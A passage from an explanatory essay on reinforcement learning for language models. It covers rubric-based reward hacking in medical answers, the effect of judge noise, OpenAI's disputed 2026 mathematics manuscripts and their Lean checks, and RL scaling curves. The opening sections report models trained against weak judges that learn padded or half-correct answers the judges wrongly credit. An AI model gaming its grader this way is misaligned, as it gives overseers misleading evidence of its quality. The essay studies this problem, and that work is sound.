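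Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on medical and scientific questions. They trained a small Qwen chat model against either a weak judge or a strong one, then had three leading models grade the results. On medical questions, the share of the weak judge's newly credited criteria that all three graders rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. On HealthBench, a separate medical test with physician-written rubrics, the model trained with the strong judge kept improving to the end, while the model trained with the weak judge peaked early and lost a quarter of its gain.

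Even the strong judge did not solve the problem. The three graders preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when they compared overall quality without them. Training had made the answers more complete, but also much longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and very little penalized errors or padding, since nobody can list every way an answer can go wrong. The graders were also language models, so doctors might disagree about which answers were better.

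Other results are more encouraging. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes an experiment in which combining answer checks with rubrics worked better than using either alone. In a small run reported in *Autorubric* (2026), the average rubric score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 and then began to fall, and the judging cost only about $12. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training still works when some rewards are wrong.

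Whether mistakes matter depends on their pattern. Suppose a judge reverses its verdict at random with probability $e$. If $R$ is the correct reward, the average reward the model receives is

$$(1-e)R+e(1-R)=e+(1-2e)R$$

The constant $e$ does not affect the gradient, so random errors in 10% of verdicts shrink the average update to 80% of its size without changing its direction. But when errors depend on what the model writes, training can reinforce the answers that are wrongly credited. The judges in the medical experiment made errors of this kind. For example, they often credited an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, and a model can learn to write such answers.

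### From exam answers to research mathematics

General-purpose models have gone furthest beyond their known training tasks in research mathematics. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart (OpenAI, 2026). Points in a row give $n-1$ pairs, and a square grid gives nearly $2n$. Finer grids do slightly better, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better than that. For any fixed $c>0$, he expected the number of pairs to stay below $n^{1+c}$ once $n$ is large enough.

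On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had found a counterexample. *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* (Shein, 2026) gives the company's account that the model was a general-purpose reasoning model and that outside mathematicians reviewed the result. Quanta Magazine called the result the first historically significant proof by an AI model and reported that mathematicians substantially improved on it within weeks. They could hardly have done that without understanding the argument, so this is the best-checked of OpenAI's major results.

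It also differs from an earlier claim by an OpenAI manager that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had only retrieved published solutions, though this was still useful.

The line between the two is not always clear. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten more results on long-standing problems. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results, including one on how tightly balls can be packed in 1,000 or more dimensions, used ideas from recent papers without proper credit. If a proof borrows its central idea, it can still be valid, but it is weaker evidence that the model found the idea itself.

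On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, and OpenAI published the results it considered significant. The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about which problems computers can solve approximately.

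### What others have checked

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on that manuscript, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the sign error, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

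By late November, about 42% of the main results had a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones (Infobae). An advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings.

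A Lean check also verifies only the Lean code, which may not match the written proof. In September, OpenAI published a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, along with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then found that the Lean proof does not match the written one, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen still thinks the code probably proves the result, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

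Lean can confirm a theorem, but people must still decide whether it is the one they wanted proved. On 26 October, OpenAI claimed to have proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. According to *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a critical post on a Columbia University mathematics site, the physicists who examined the material mainly confirmed that the Lean code matches the written claims. An earlier post there, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, argues that OpenAI proved a kind of existence that the official statement of the prize problem explicitly excludes.

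This is close to Gwern's worry about worthwhile theorems. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the manuscripts as AI slop, and some of the questions were so specific that several mathematicians suspected the model had chosen them itself. But Michael Douglas of Harvard saw the start of a new era for mathematics (Infobae), and mathematicians had cared about the unit distance problem for decades.

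Epoch AI's mathematical forecast looks well on course, but nobody has tested it as stated. It concerns arbitrary statements and a comparison with the best people, whereas OpenAI chose which results to publish. Sutherland has asked the company to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which would help test the forecast. The successes provide little evidence about the other half of the forecast, since mathematics is the clearest case of a pure reasoning task. They do require more than a correct final answer, which is what DeepSeek rewarded when it trained R1 in mathematics. But OpenAI has not said whether it rewarded this model for proofs that pass Lean, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the skill transferred from easier problems.

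### How much one verdict can teach

Even where a reliable check exists, it provides little information. A verdict of right or wrong carries at most one bit, as much as a fair coin toss. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, the average is

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A pass-or-fail result carries 1 bit on average at a success rate of 50%, 0.47 bits at 10% and only 0.08 bits at 1%, because an expected failure provides almost no information. In ordinary text, a token to which the model gave a 1 in 8 chance carries 3 bits, so a document of 10,000 such tokens carries 30,000 bits, compared with 0.08 bits for the result of an equally long attempt at a problem the model solves 1% of the time.

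The comparison exaggerates the disadvantage, because most of the information in a document concerns its particular names and wording, while a verdict concerns exactly what the developer wants to improve. R1-Zero's roughly 5.3 million answer checks supplied at most 5.3 million bits, less than a megabyte, yet its AIME accuracy rose by 62 percentage points. Such a small amount of information can have a large effect if the base model can already use the right methods and training only has to select them. Selecting one method out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits. Teaching a model a new science this way would take far more, which is consistent with the very small gains in reach on physics that Yang measured in released models.

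The disadvantage grows as tasks get longer. An agent that works for a day before anyone can judge the result gets one verdict a day, however much it writes. A rubric score can carry more than one bit because it can take many values, but some of that extra information will reflect the judge's mistakes.

### What more reinforcement learning buys

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord used the two curves in OpenAI's o1 announcement to estimate how much compute further progress would take. On a logarithmic axis, accuracy rose about half as steeply with training compute as with test-time compute. The same gain therefore takes twice as many factors of ten in training, so a gain that takes 100 times as much compute per answer would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Ord combined this with estimates of how test-time compute compares with pretraining, and concluded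 that reinforcement learning would have to grow about a million-fold to match the improvement from one GPT generation to the next.

Developers could ignore this at first because reinforcement learning was a small part of their budgets. When it accounts for 1% of training costs, making it ten times larger raises the total by 9%. When it accounts for half, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times larger. Epoch AI saw the small starting budget as a reason to expect rapid gains from the next few tenfold increases. Ord asked what happens after that, so the two views are compatible.

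Ord's estimate relies on little data, only one model's results on one exam. It assumes that a tenfold increase in compute spans the same width on both of OpenAI's unlabeled axes and that the training method stays as it was in 2024.

Khatri and colleagues (2025) supplied better measurements in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total. They found that accuracy follows an S-shaped curve. If $R_0$ is the starting accuracy, $C$ is the training compute and $A$ is the ceiling, then

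$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

The model has made half of its total gain when $C$ reaches $C_{\text{mid}}$, and $B$ sets how steeply accuracy rises. Suppose accuracy starts at 20%, the ceiling is 60% and $B$ is 1. Accuracy is then 40% at $C_{\text{mid}}$, 56% with ten times as much compute and 59.6% with a hundred times as much, so the last tenfold increase adds about three points.

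A curve like this levels off, which seems to support Ord, but the height of its ceiling depends on the training setup. Khatri and colleagues found that some choices of method changed only how quickly a model approached its ceiling, while others raised the ceiling, as did larger models and longer solutions. A developer whose run levels off can therefore change the setup instead of using more compute for little gain. The researchers could also predict the later part of a 100,000 GPU-hour run from its earlier part, so a developer can anticipate the plateau. Their curves measured accuracy on new problems like those in training, so they can't be used to predict how far the gains will transfer.

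The newest models show that progress continued into late 2026, but it is unclear how much training compute this took, because OpenAI has not published how much reinforcement learning went into GPT-6 Astra or the model that wrote the manuscripts. Some of the improvement came from longer thinking. o1 typically thought for seconds, whereas the Navier–Stokes solution took about 88 hours, plus 17 to formalize and check it, according to Mint. Unlike training, this thinking has to be repeated for every new problem.

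### Whether reasoning training bent the overall trend

Like Epoch AI's index, METR's measure of task length suggests that AI progress sped up around the time reasoning models appeared. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimates that this length has doubled every 196 days since 2019 and every 89 days since 2024. These rates amount to 3.6-fold and about 17-fold growth a year. Because the 196-day figure includes the faster growth since 2024, growth before 2024 must have been slower than that figure suggests.

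METR's faster period begins more than eight months before o1, and the bend in Epoch AI's index, in April 2024, also precedes o1. Reasoning training could still be the main cause, because an analyst who fits two straight lines to a few dozen scores can easily misplace the bend by several months. But given that uncertainty, any other change that began in 2024 could also have contributed. Developers were also improving their pretraining data, adding phases such as mid-training, spending more on computation and building better software for agents.

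METR's measure cannot separate these causes, since any of them can make a model more reliable. By LeCun's formula, with steps in place of tokens, a model that fails each step with probability $e$ completes tasks of about $0.69/e$ steps half the time. Cutting the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% doubles that length, from 69 steps to 138, whether the improvement came from reinforcement learning or from better training text.

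The speed-up is concentrated in programming and mathematics, as we would expect from reasoning training if its gains depend on checkable answers. This pattern is more informative than the dates, but developers also focused their other efforts on these subjects, which could also explain it. Comparing the same base model before and after reinforcement learning avoids this problem. DeepSeek's comparison of V3-Base with R1-Zero is strong evidence that reinforcement learning caused large gains on mathematics exams. Measuring its contribution to the overall trend would require the same comparison for each leading model across the full range of benchmarks, and only the developers have the models to run it.
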